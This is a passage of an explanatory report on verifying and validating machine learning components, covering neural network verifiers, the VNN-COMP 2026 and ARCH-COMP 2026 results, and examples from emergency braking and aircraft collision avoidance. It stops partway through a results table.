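# Automating the verification and validation of AI: what frameworks and tools can do, and where they fall short on machine learning components

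## What verification and validation are, and what a learned component changes

Engineers verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' real needs in the setting where they use it. The slides in Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) phrase these checks as the questions "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and "Did I solve the correct problem?"

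Engineers were doing verification and validation (V&V) long before AI. Programs now do much of the work, and many systems contain a machine learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The usual example is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are mostly right.

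Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example: sensors monitor the road, software detects an imminent crash, and the car brakes if the driver does not. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made such systems compulsory on new light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the car must brake by itself at any forward speed above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. To verify a car against that rule, engineers can drive it at a dummy on a track and check that it stops. Validation is harder because the aim is fewer injuries on real roads. A car could pass every scenario in the standard and still risk a rear-end collision by braking hard for a shadow that no scenario contains.

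The written requirement can also be wrong. The Federal Register's later amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the test scenario for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. Verifying a system against the faulty scenario would not have corrected that error. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe carmakers as unsure, after litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration, whether the rule's September 2029 deadline will stand.

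### Testing, analysis, tools and frameworks

Testing conventionally means running all or part of a system on chosen inputs and comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ISO/IEC's draft technical specification 42119-3, uses the term "V&V analysis" for other methods, covering formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It says this analysis "complements but does not involve testing".

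Formal methods use mathematical models and logic to show that a property holds, ideally in every case the model covers. Simulation runs the system in an artificial environment, where engineers can repeat dangerous events, such as a child running into the road, as often as they like. Evaluation measures the system with benchmark scores, counts of each kind of error, tests of whether people can follow an explanation, and calibration measures, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Engineers can apply formal methods from early in a project, while the draft reserves simulation for after a prototype exists.

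This scheme has no separate branch for monitoring. It places monitoring under formal methods when the monitor checks a running system against constraints that engineers fixed in advance, and under evaluation when the monitor detects drift in a model's behaviour. The division makes some sense, because a program that checks whether the brakes engage within a set time of a pedestrian alert applies a formal rule, while one that compares this winter's camera images with the training images uses statistics. But both programs check a system already in use, when it may be possible to intervene before harm is done, and engineers who rely on monitoring tend to treat it as a separate approach.

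Analysis and testing are also harder to separate than the definition suggests. The same draft lists user acceptance testing as a method of evaluation, and bias and fairness testing among the objectives of formal methods. The distinction is still useful because a proof and a drive on a test track are different kinds of evidence, but the classification of a borderline method should not matter much.

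The document is still a draft. National bodies voted on it between July and September 2025, and ISO recorded its return to the committee on 30 October. A revised version was registered for formal approval on 6 February 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026). ISO's *Stage codes* place this stage just before a ballot, with publication coming later. The details above come from the July 2025 text, but the revised scope names the same three branches. ISO/IEC published the companion document on testing, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), in November 2025.

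In this report, a tool performs one kind of check. A framework links models, requirements, several checks and their results, so that an engineer can see which evidence supports which requirement. *AI Verification Tools*, a set of slides by Agogino, describes software that one group at NASA's Ames Research Center has built. The group's tools include SafeDNN, which extracts rules from a neural network and uses them to verify properties, AdaStress, which searches a simulation for failures and learns where they are likely, and R2U2, which monitors a running system. AdvoCATE is closer to a framework because it connects hazards to requirements and keeps the arguments and evidence together.

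### Four steps, one of them usually automatic

For formal methods, the ISO/IEC draft describes a sequence: write formal specifications, create an abstract model of the system, apply verification tools, and keep monitoring the system in real conditions. A slightly different split fits simulation and evaluation as well. For emergency braking it looks like this:

1. State the requirement. "Brake for pedestrians" has to become something a program can check, for instance that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h stops short of any pedestrian who is standing in its lane when the car is 40 metres away.
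2. Build a model of the system and its surroundings. This takes in the car's brakes and tyres, the camera, the light, the wet road and the ways people walk. For measurement on data the model is cruder, since a set of recorded images simply stands in for the world.
3. Run the check. A solver looks for a proof, a simulator plays thousands of encounters, or a script scores the network on the images.
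4. Judge the result. Would a real pedestrian ever move like the one in the failing run? Is one miss in ten thousand acceptable? If the proof succeeded, does it carry over from the model to the car?

When developers call a tool "automated", they often mean the third step. Given a requirement and a model, the program runs without help and gets through far more cases than a person could. But a person still had to choose the 40-metre figure and decide that the simulated rain was realistic enough.

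The other steps can be partly automated. For the first step, NASA's FRET turns natural-language requirements into formal ones, although an engineer still has to know what to require. Programs can also do part of the fourth step. Some verifiers work on a simplified copy of a network, and when they find a counterexample (a concrete input that violates the specification), they can check whether the original network fails on it too. If it does not, the verifier refines the copy and tries again. Other problems still need a person. When a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the ISO/IEC draft advises strengthening the conditions or adding known facts about the network, and it notes that finding such facts takes further analysis.

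To judge a result, an engineer also has to know what a verifier's answer is worth, and two technical terms describe that. A verifier is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property does hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it confirms every property that holds. Two useless verifiers show the difference:

- One that answers "not proved" to every question is sound, because it never wrongly reports that a property holds, but it is not complete.
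- One that answers "holds" to every question is complete, because it confirms every true property, but it is not sound.

An incomplete verifier wastes engineers' time on false alarms about safe cars, and an unsound one can pass a dangerous car. The ISO/IEC draft also gives these definitions, but just before them it defines soundness as the ability to identify all valid behaviours and completeness as the ability to identify all invalid ones. This nearly swaps the two terms, so readers should check which meaning a tool's documentation uses. Soundness covers only the third step, so if the model of the road is poor, a sound verifier's answer is correct for that model but may be wrong for the real road.

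### What ordinary code has and a network lacks

Putting a neural network into the car does not change the goal. Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a handbook article for systems engineers, that the high-level definitions of V&V stay the same and that engineers treat the AI part as one more subsystem. The neural network does change how much engineers have to work with.

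In a braking controller with no learned component, an engineer can trace the requirement about 6.2 mph to the line of code that compares the car's speed with that number, and a reviewer can read the line and notice a typing error. Engineers can record which statements and branches the tests ran, so they can see any branch that no test reached. If someone changes the threshold, colleagues can find the other parts of the program that use it and check those again. Ordinary programs can still behave unexpectedly, but the methods for finding such behavior rely on this structure.

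The requirements for a network that recognises pedestrians mention pedestrians and lanes, but the network works on pixel values and weights, and usually nobody can point to the weights that implement "pedestrian". *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, which is about automated driving, calls this a semantic gap. Engineers use symbols to write the requirements and the operational design domain (the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as daylight and dry roads), but the learned component works statistically. Inspecting the network does not help much either, because by Agogino's figures a small image-processing network has hundreds of thousands of neurons (the units that make up a network) and a large one has millions.

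Code coverage means little for a typical image network, which performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. A single photograph of an empty car park exercises practically all of its code without testing whether it can recognise pedestrians. Researchers have proposed substitutes, but Pullum finds no clear best practice among them. Testing therefore relies more on the data, which must cover the situations the car will meet, and Pullum sees no strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough. Testers also may not know the right answer for every input, because whether a half-hidden shape at dusk counts as a pedestrian is sometimes a matter of opinion.

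Suppose the network misses people at dusk, and the developers try to fix this by retraining it on more pictures taken at dusk. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, including those it uses at noon. Engineers call this "change anything, change everything". Strictly speaking, the evidence gathered before the retraining describes a different function, so the developers have to run the checks again.

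*Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* argues that current V&V strategies are ineffective for AI-enabled systems because they assume that a system's behaviour stays the same throughout its life, whereas a learning system changes its own behaviour. This objection is serious for a component that keeps learning in use, but weaker for a network whose weights the developers freeze before sale, as is common in cars. The behaviour of a frozen network changes when the maker sends an update, and the maker can repeat the checks before sending it.

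### How the field split

The car industry ran into these problems about a decade ago. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries. They started from ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electronic systems, which calls for code inspection and structural coverage. Workshop participants could not see how to apply it to a neural network. They wondered, for example, whether a misclassified image could count as a hardware failure, since the standard already has target values for those.

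In the survey, 29 of the 49 respondents said their organisations found V&V of machine learning features particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. This was a convenience sample from 2017, and none of the respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the numbers are only a rough guide to opinion. The literature review has probably aged better. Nearly half of the papers dated from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace researchers were working on neural networks for flight control, so the problem was not new in 2017. None of the solutions in the papers dealt with how to specify requirements, the first of the four steps.

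Borg and colleagues also found that researchers and practitioners agreed more on the problems than on the solutions. Academic papers mostly proposed formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods. Practitioners rated simulated test cases the most promising and probabilistic methods the least promising.

That division partly survives in the five views people hold today. Formal methods researchers, many of them in universities, trust proof because only a proof covers the cases nobody thought to try. Engineers of cars and other physical machines tend to prefer simulation, which can include the whole vehicle and the traffic around it. A third group accepts that nobody will prove the network safe and wants a run-time monitor, a program that checks the running system and can trigger a safe response. The Swedish workshops favoured this under the name "safety cage", and a US Air Force study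 had earlier called for something similar. Machine learning developers mostly rely on measuring the model's performance on data. They need these measurements to build the model anyway, and can still make them when nobody can write a precise specification, as with language models. Safety engineers want to combine all of these methods in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Few people hold only one of these views, and Agogino's group at NASA builds tools for at least four of them.

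## The case for proof: how solvers check a neural network

The case for proof is that a neural network has too many possible inputs to test one by one. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If every value can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the photograph has about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants, which a person could not tell apart. A proof covers all of them, including the ones an attacker would pick, while a test runs the network on only one.

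Tiny changes to an input sometimes flip a network's answer, and an attacker can exploit them. Developers usually look for these counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that makes the network do worse. But PGD can fail to find counterexamples that exist. The team behind a verifier called α,β-CROWN built a benchmark with counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on PGD for its counterexamples, found none in the benchmark's 60 queries, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A PGD search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, though the benchmark is artificial and is little guide to how often PGD misses failures in ordinary networks.

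### What the solver has to decide

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs, and an output that the network must never produce for any input in that region. The best-known queries come from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, such as their distance and speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system selects the advice with the lowest score. In one query, the region contains every situation in which the intruder is close, almost straight ahead and approaching, and the network must never give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

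For images, the region usually contains every picture whose pixel values lie within some distance ε of a given photograph, and the forbidden outputs are any labels that differ from the photograph's. Researchers call a network locally robust around that photograph if no picture in the region produces a forbidden output.

The solver searches the region for an input that leads to the forbidden output. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineer has a failure to study. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It can also run out of time, in which case the engineer doesn't learn whether the property holds.

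To search systematically, a solver first turns the network into constraints. Most of the network's arithmetic is weighted sums, which are linear equations. The exception is the activation function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For an input z and output a, the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and either a = 0 or a = z.

The "either/or" causes nearly all the difficulty. One way to encode it is with a switch d that is 0 or 1. If z lies between −2 and 2, the extra constraints are a ≤ 2d and a ≤ z + 2(1 − d). Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. Once every switch is set, only linear constraints remain, and computers solve those quickly even when there are many. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 300 switches, which have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible settings. The general problem is NP-hard, and every known method takes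 exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools succeed by ruling out huge numbers of settings at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The check that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through each operation in turn. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂. The left ReLU outputs 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the right one only when x₂ is −1, so y can't reach 4.

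In deeper networks such losses can compound. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which a calculation rotates and shrinks a pair of numbers at every step and takes in a new input of size at most ε. The true values never exceed about 4.7ε, but after 50 steps the interval bound is more than 20,000ε. The bound grows because the intervals describe an upright box, and an upright box around a rotated one has to be larger.

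Linear relaxation does better because it keeps track of the inputs. On a graph from −2 to 2, ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line from its left end to its right end lies on or above it everywhere, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. (Letting the switch d take fractional values gives the same line: adding the constraints a ≤ 2d and a ≤ z + 2 − 2d yields 2a ≤ z + 2.) Using this line for both ReLUs gives

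y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels out. In a deep network, the tool substitutes such lines layer by layer, working back from the output until only the inputs are left. It also needs lines that lie below ReLU. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 does, so the tool can search for the slope that gives the tightest final bound.

A bound of 3 still does not prove that y stays below 2.5, so the solver has to split the problem into cases:

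- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the left ReLU outputs 0. Then y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2, and this case needs no more work.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the left ReLU passes its input through. Relaxing the right one still only gives y ≤ 3, so the solver splits again. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

So y never exceeds 2, and the specification holds. The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

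This procedure is called branch and bound. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the solver only had to finish three cases because it settled one of them without splitting it further. The saving is small here, but in a large network one early bound can remove billions of combinations. Linear relaxation would have proved a looser specification, y ≤ 3.5, without any splitting. With a stricter one, y ≤ 1.5, the input (1, 0) would have been a counterexample.

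A ReLU needs no split when its input keeps the same sign throughout the region. The difficulty of a query therefore depends heavily on how many ReLUs are "unstable", with inputs that can take either sign. For the competition benchmark they proposed, Li and Nguyen wrote a program that turns a network into another with exactly the same outputs but more unstable ReLUs, and the new network is harder to verify.

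### From Reluplex to current tools

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex and tested it on ACAS Xu, which has 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, and delayed splitting them into cases as long as possible. The ACAS Xu queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also combines simplex with this lazy treatment of ReLUs, according to König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025).

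In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. Many of the proofs took α,β-CROWN about two seconds. Some of the gain over Reluplex comes from hardware, since Reluplex ran on an ordinary processor and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor (GPU), but the methods have also changed.

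α,β-CROWN, which teams at several American universities and RWTH Aachen developed, spends most of its effort on linear relaxation and branch and bound. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The β refers to a way of feeding each split back into the bounds, so that a branch in which x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 benefits from that fact. All of this is simple arithmetic on large matrices, which suits GPUs.

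NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of ReLU signs leads to a contradiction, it records a rule against that combination and uses the rule to skip other branches. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, relies on zonotopes, many-sided shapes that, unlike boxes, can represent how two quantities depend on the same input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, treats such methods as abstract interpretation and says they "can make stupid mistakes" when the shapes are too coarse. More detailed shapes give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN also use splitting to make up for the precision their shapes or lines lose.

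Tools can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but poorly for image networks, which have thousands.

### What the tools achieved in 2026

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with networks in a common file format and specifications in a shared language, VNN-LIB. A correct proof or valid counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and every benchmark has the same weight.

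The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 ranked tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries, plus an extended track of 6 benchmarks with 245 queries. These are some of the results for the regular track, with the share solved calculated from the published counts:

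| Rank | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 59.0% | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 544 | 1,007 |

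α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. The runner-up, vibecheck, was a newcomer whose developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant.

A property counts as solved if the solver either proves it or finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the properties and refuted 35%, which together make up its 93.8%. A single benchmark, safeNLP, accounts for 32% of all the queries, and its two networks have only about 4,000 parameters (mostly weights) each. Without safeNLP, the share solved by α,β-CROWN falls only to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls from 46% to 32%.

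SuperSimple, which Kaulen designed to be as plain as possible, is a useful baseline. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and stops without branching if neither settles the query. Two thirds of its successes were counterexamples, and it produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Branching and the other refinements therefore account for most of the proofs, at least on these benchmarks. However, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which suggests that this benchmark has become too easy to separate good tools from basic ones.

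The tools will probably do worse in ordinary use, for two reasons. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, which probably favours problems that several tools can handle. Developers also see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. König instead ran eight verifiers from around 2022 with default settings on 79 networks that classify small images. Between them, the three GPU tools solved 2,308 of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, but only 948 were solved by all three. König concluded that the leading tools complement each other, so a practitioner would benefit from running several. Running several may matter less now, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as any rival on 22 of the 24 regular benchmarks, though again with tuning.

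### How large are the networks?

Supporters of proof can point to large networks such as VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN solved every query about it, which is remarkable given that an ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons. But there were only 18 queries, each about changes to one photograph. Some alter a single pixel and others all 150,528 input values, and the benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes. These proofs give an engineer very little information about how VGG16 behaves on other photographs.

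The number of parameters also doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its queries. The hard queries combine many free inputs with many unstable ReLUs. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the standard programs must fit all the weights and relaxation coefficients onto one GPU, and they adapt α,β-CROWN's framework to spread them over several. This should allow larger networks, but it does not reduce the exponential number of cases.

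The α,β-CROWN team had to shrink more modern networks before anyone could verify them. One such design is the vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, which combine information from different patches of the image. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and at most 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler component. The resulting networks correctly classify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same collection.

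Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties, each of which allowed every pixel value to change by one step out of 255. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. That result is hard to assess because the team had removed nearly every query with a known counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

YOLO, a family of networks that find and label objects in a picture, matters more for cars. The competition's version of YOLOv2 has a much smaller main section than the original and takes 52-by-52-pixel images. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties for this network. Each property requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the right object after a small change to the image. A detector that also reported a nonexistent object would pass, so this specification would not catch errors such as mistaking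 a shadow for an obstacle, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

The results on the traffic sign benchmark are less encouraging. Its three networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and classify between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, so the networks violate those properties and no verifier could prove them.

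Proof seems to work best on small networks whose inputs are measurements rather than pixels. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings taken during flight. Some of its properties would matter to an engineer, such as the requirement that the estimate move in the right direction when certain readings get worse. Seven tools solved all 62 queries, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

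### Making networks easier to prove

Supporters have a good reply to the problem of scale, which is that developers can train a network so that proofs become easier. In the usual method, they compute interval bounds around each training example during training and penalise the network whenever those bounds would allow a wrong answer. Over time the network settles on weights for which even crude bounds are tight. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes related theoretical results that close to a given network there is another one that interval bounds can handle, although building it would probably take exponential effort.

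Kaulen used a recent method of this kind to train six image classifiers for the competition, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change. For the smaller of the two network sizes, the results were:

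| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A certified accuracy of 66% is an achievement, because each image counted in it comes with a guarantee that no amount of testing could provide. But the network becomes less accurate on unaltered images. This looks like a bad trade for a network that detects pedestrians, because the car would miss more real people in exchange for a proof about changes too small to see. It may be a better trade where attackers are the main concern, or for a small network that can keep its accuracy.

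The verifier is also becoming a bottleneck. About 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out. A wider version of the first network in the table had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). Its queries also timed out more often (14.3%, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network), so it is unclear whether the wider network is less robust or only harder to verify.

### Settling for probability

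Another approach is to accept less than certainty. *NNV3* (2026) describes the latest version of a Vanderbilt University tool that offers both ordinary sound analysis and a probabilistic mode. The probabilistic mode runs the network on samples from the input region and uses statistics to estimate a range that will contain most of the outputs. This mode doesn't analyze individual ReLUs, so it can handle much larger networks.

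If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand inputs chosen in the same way would fail. That may be enough when failures come from random noise, but it doesn't help much against an attacker, who will not choose at random. With a failure rate below one in a thousand, up to 10¹⁴⁶² of the 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants of a small photograph could still fail, and the attacker needs only one. Sampling of this kind lacks the main advantage that supporters claim for proof, although a probabilistic guarantee about a large network may be more useful than no guarantee.

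### Where language models stand

Proofs about large language models are at a much earlier stage. One difficulty is attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so straight lines approximate it poorly. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose adjustable linear bounds for these products. Another difficulty is length. Xie and Alanwar point out that existing verifiers for sequence models work on inputs of a fixed length and need more computation as that length grows. They derive guarantees that hold for certain contexts of any length, and the computation required does not depend on the length. But these guarantees apply to models with a simpler kind of memory than a transformer's, and the tests used small models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead suggests relating transformers to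 simpler abstract machines that theorists already know how to analyse.

safeNLP, the benchmark with a third of the competition's queries, does concern language, but the proofs leave the language model out. A model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark cuts down to 30. A tiny classifier then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools verify only the classifier, on boxes drawn around the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence at all, since a point inside the box need not be the encoding of real text. A verified classifier could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger model.

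*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and which OpenAI released in 2019. It certifies properties of the model's attention heads and output when the numbers that represent each word change slightly. By the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 amount to between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest other token (a word or piece of a word), so a certificate for changes this small does not cover replacing even one word.

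Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but for those that span several layers, they estimated an error term by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 attempts, which is reassuring, but a verifier that relies on a sampled estimate does not meet the usual definition of sound. On a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, the method certified 41% of cases, while an attack failed to break 91%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

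Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Researchers often interpret a language model through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into a short list of features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff prove upper limits on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the original numbers when someone rewords the input. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2.

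They hope eventually to chain such results through the whole model by showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region already checked for the next. The regions they can check are still too small, by a factor of about five in the layer they retrained. Better verifiers might close this gap, but they could not prove a property that is false. For example, GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time when Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym.

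## Proof for a whole control loop

Each query in the verification competition concerns a single run of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each command affects the controller's next input. For example, a proof of the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead shows that the network outputs a turn command, but not whether the turn is sharp enough or whether the system will reverse it a few seconds later.

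In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the complete system, with all 45 networks and the motion of both aircraft. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began at a safe distance. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite list of inputs.

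The search usually found a path in less than a minute, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other when the path was replayed without the rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. For aircraft at different altitudes, it took about 21 million encounters on average to produce one near-collision. The system may still prevent far more collisions than it causes, but proofs about its separate networks could not have ruled out these near-collisions.

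### Following the loop step by step

Engineers call the machine under control the plant, and the controller and plant together form a closed loop. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the usual alternation, for a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between:

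1. Take a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound every command the network could give for a state in that set, with the bound propagation that solvers use on single networks.
3. Bound every state the plant could reach by the next update under any of those commands.
4. Use the result as the new starting set, and repeat.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for the period covered. If one does, the analysis is inconclusive, because the sets also include states that never occur, and the unsafe ones may all be among them.

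A small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second shows how quickly the excess can grow. In a model from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the state is the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, here in degrees. The steering angle is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. For small angles and one-second steps, the motion is roughly

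p′ = p + 0.087θ and θ′ = θ + φ.

Suppose p starts between −1 and 1 and θ between −2 and 2. The steering angle is then at most 0.74 + 0.88 = 1.62 degrees either way, so a tool that bounds the controller and the plant separately concludes that the next heading error is at most 2 + 1.62 = 3.62 degrees. Repeating the calculation gives these limits:

| Seconds | Limit on heading error from separate bounds | True limit |
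|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0° | 2.0° |
| 1 | 3.6° | 1.9° |
| 2 | 6.1° | 1.7° |
| 3 | 9.9° | 1.4° |

The aircraft is straightening out, but according to the computed set, it could swing off the runway. Bounding heading error and steering separately allows the largest rightward error to be combined with the hardest rightward steering. This controller never produces that combination because it steers to correct the error.

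Splitting the initial set removes most of the excess. If the tool cuts the heading range into 40 strips, each 0.1 degrees wide, and handles each strip separately, the limit after one second falls from 3.62 to 1.90 degrees, close to the true value of 1.86. The heading hardly varies within a narrow strip, so impossible combinations can add little to the limit. But the number of pieces multiplies with every variable the tool has to split. Ten pieces per variable make 100 boxes for the taxiing aircraft and a trillion for a drone with 12 state variables.

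Another remedy is to combine the formulas before bounding them. Substituting φ gives θ′ = 0.56θ − 0.74p, and the bound is exactly 1.86 with no splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for real networks by giving the solver the controller and the plant as one large function. Precision is still lost between steps if the tool stores each result as an axis-aligned box, because the true set often rotates, as in Xie and Alanwar's example. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), this "wrapping effect" is why errors grow rapidly when tools simply chain a network analysis to a plant analysis.

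More elaborate tools therefore store tilted or curved shapes, or carry formulas across many steps. CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), can also split the set of states partway through a run as well as at the start. On two test problems, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set into the same number of pieces.

### What four tools managed in 2026

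ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The organisers ran every tool on the same hardware but did not rank them. These are some of the results, with a dash where a tool reported none:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
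|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
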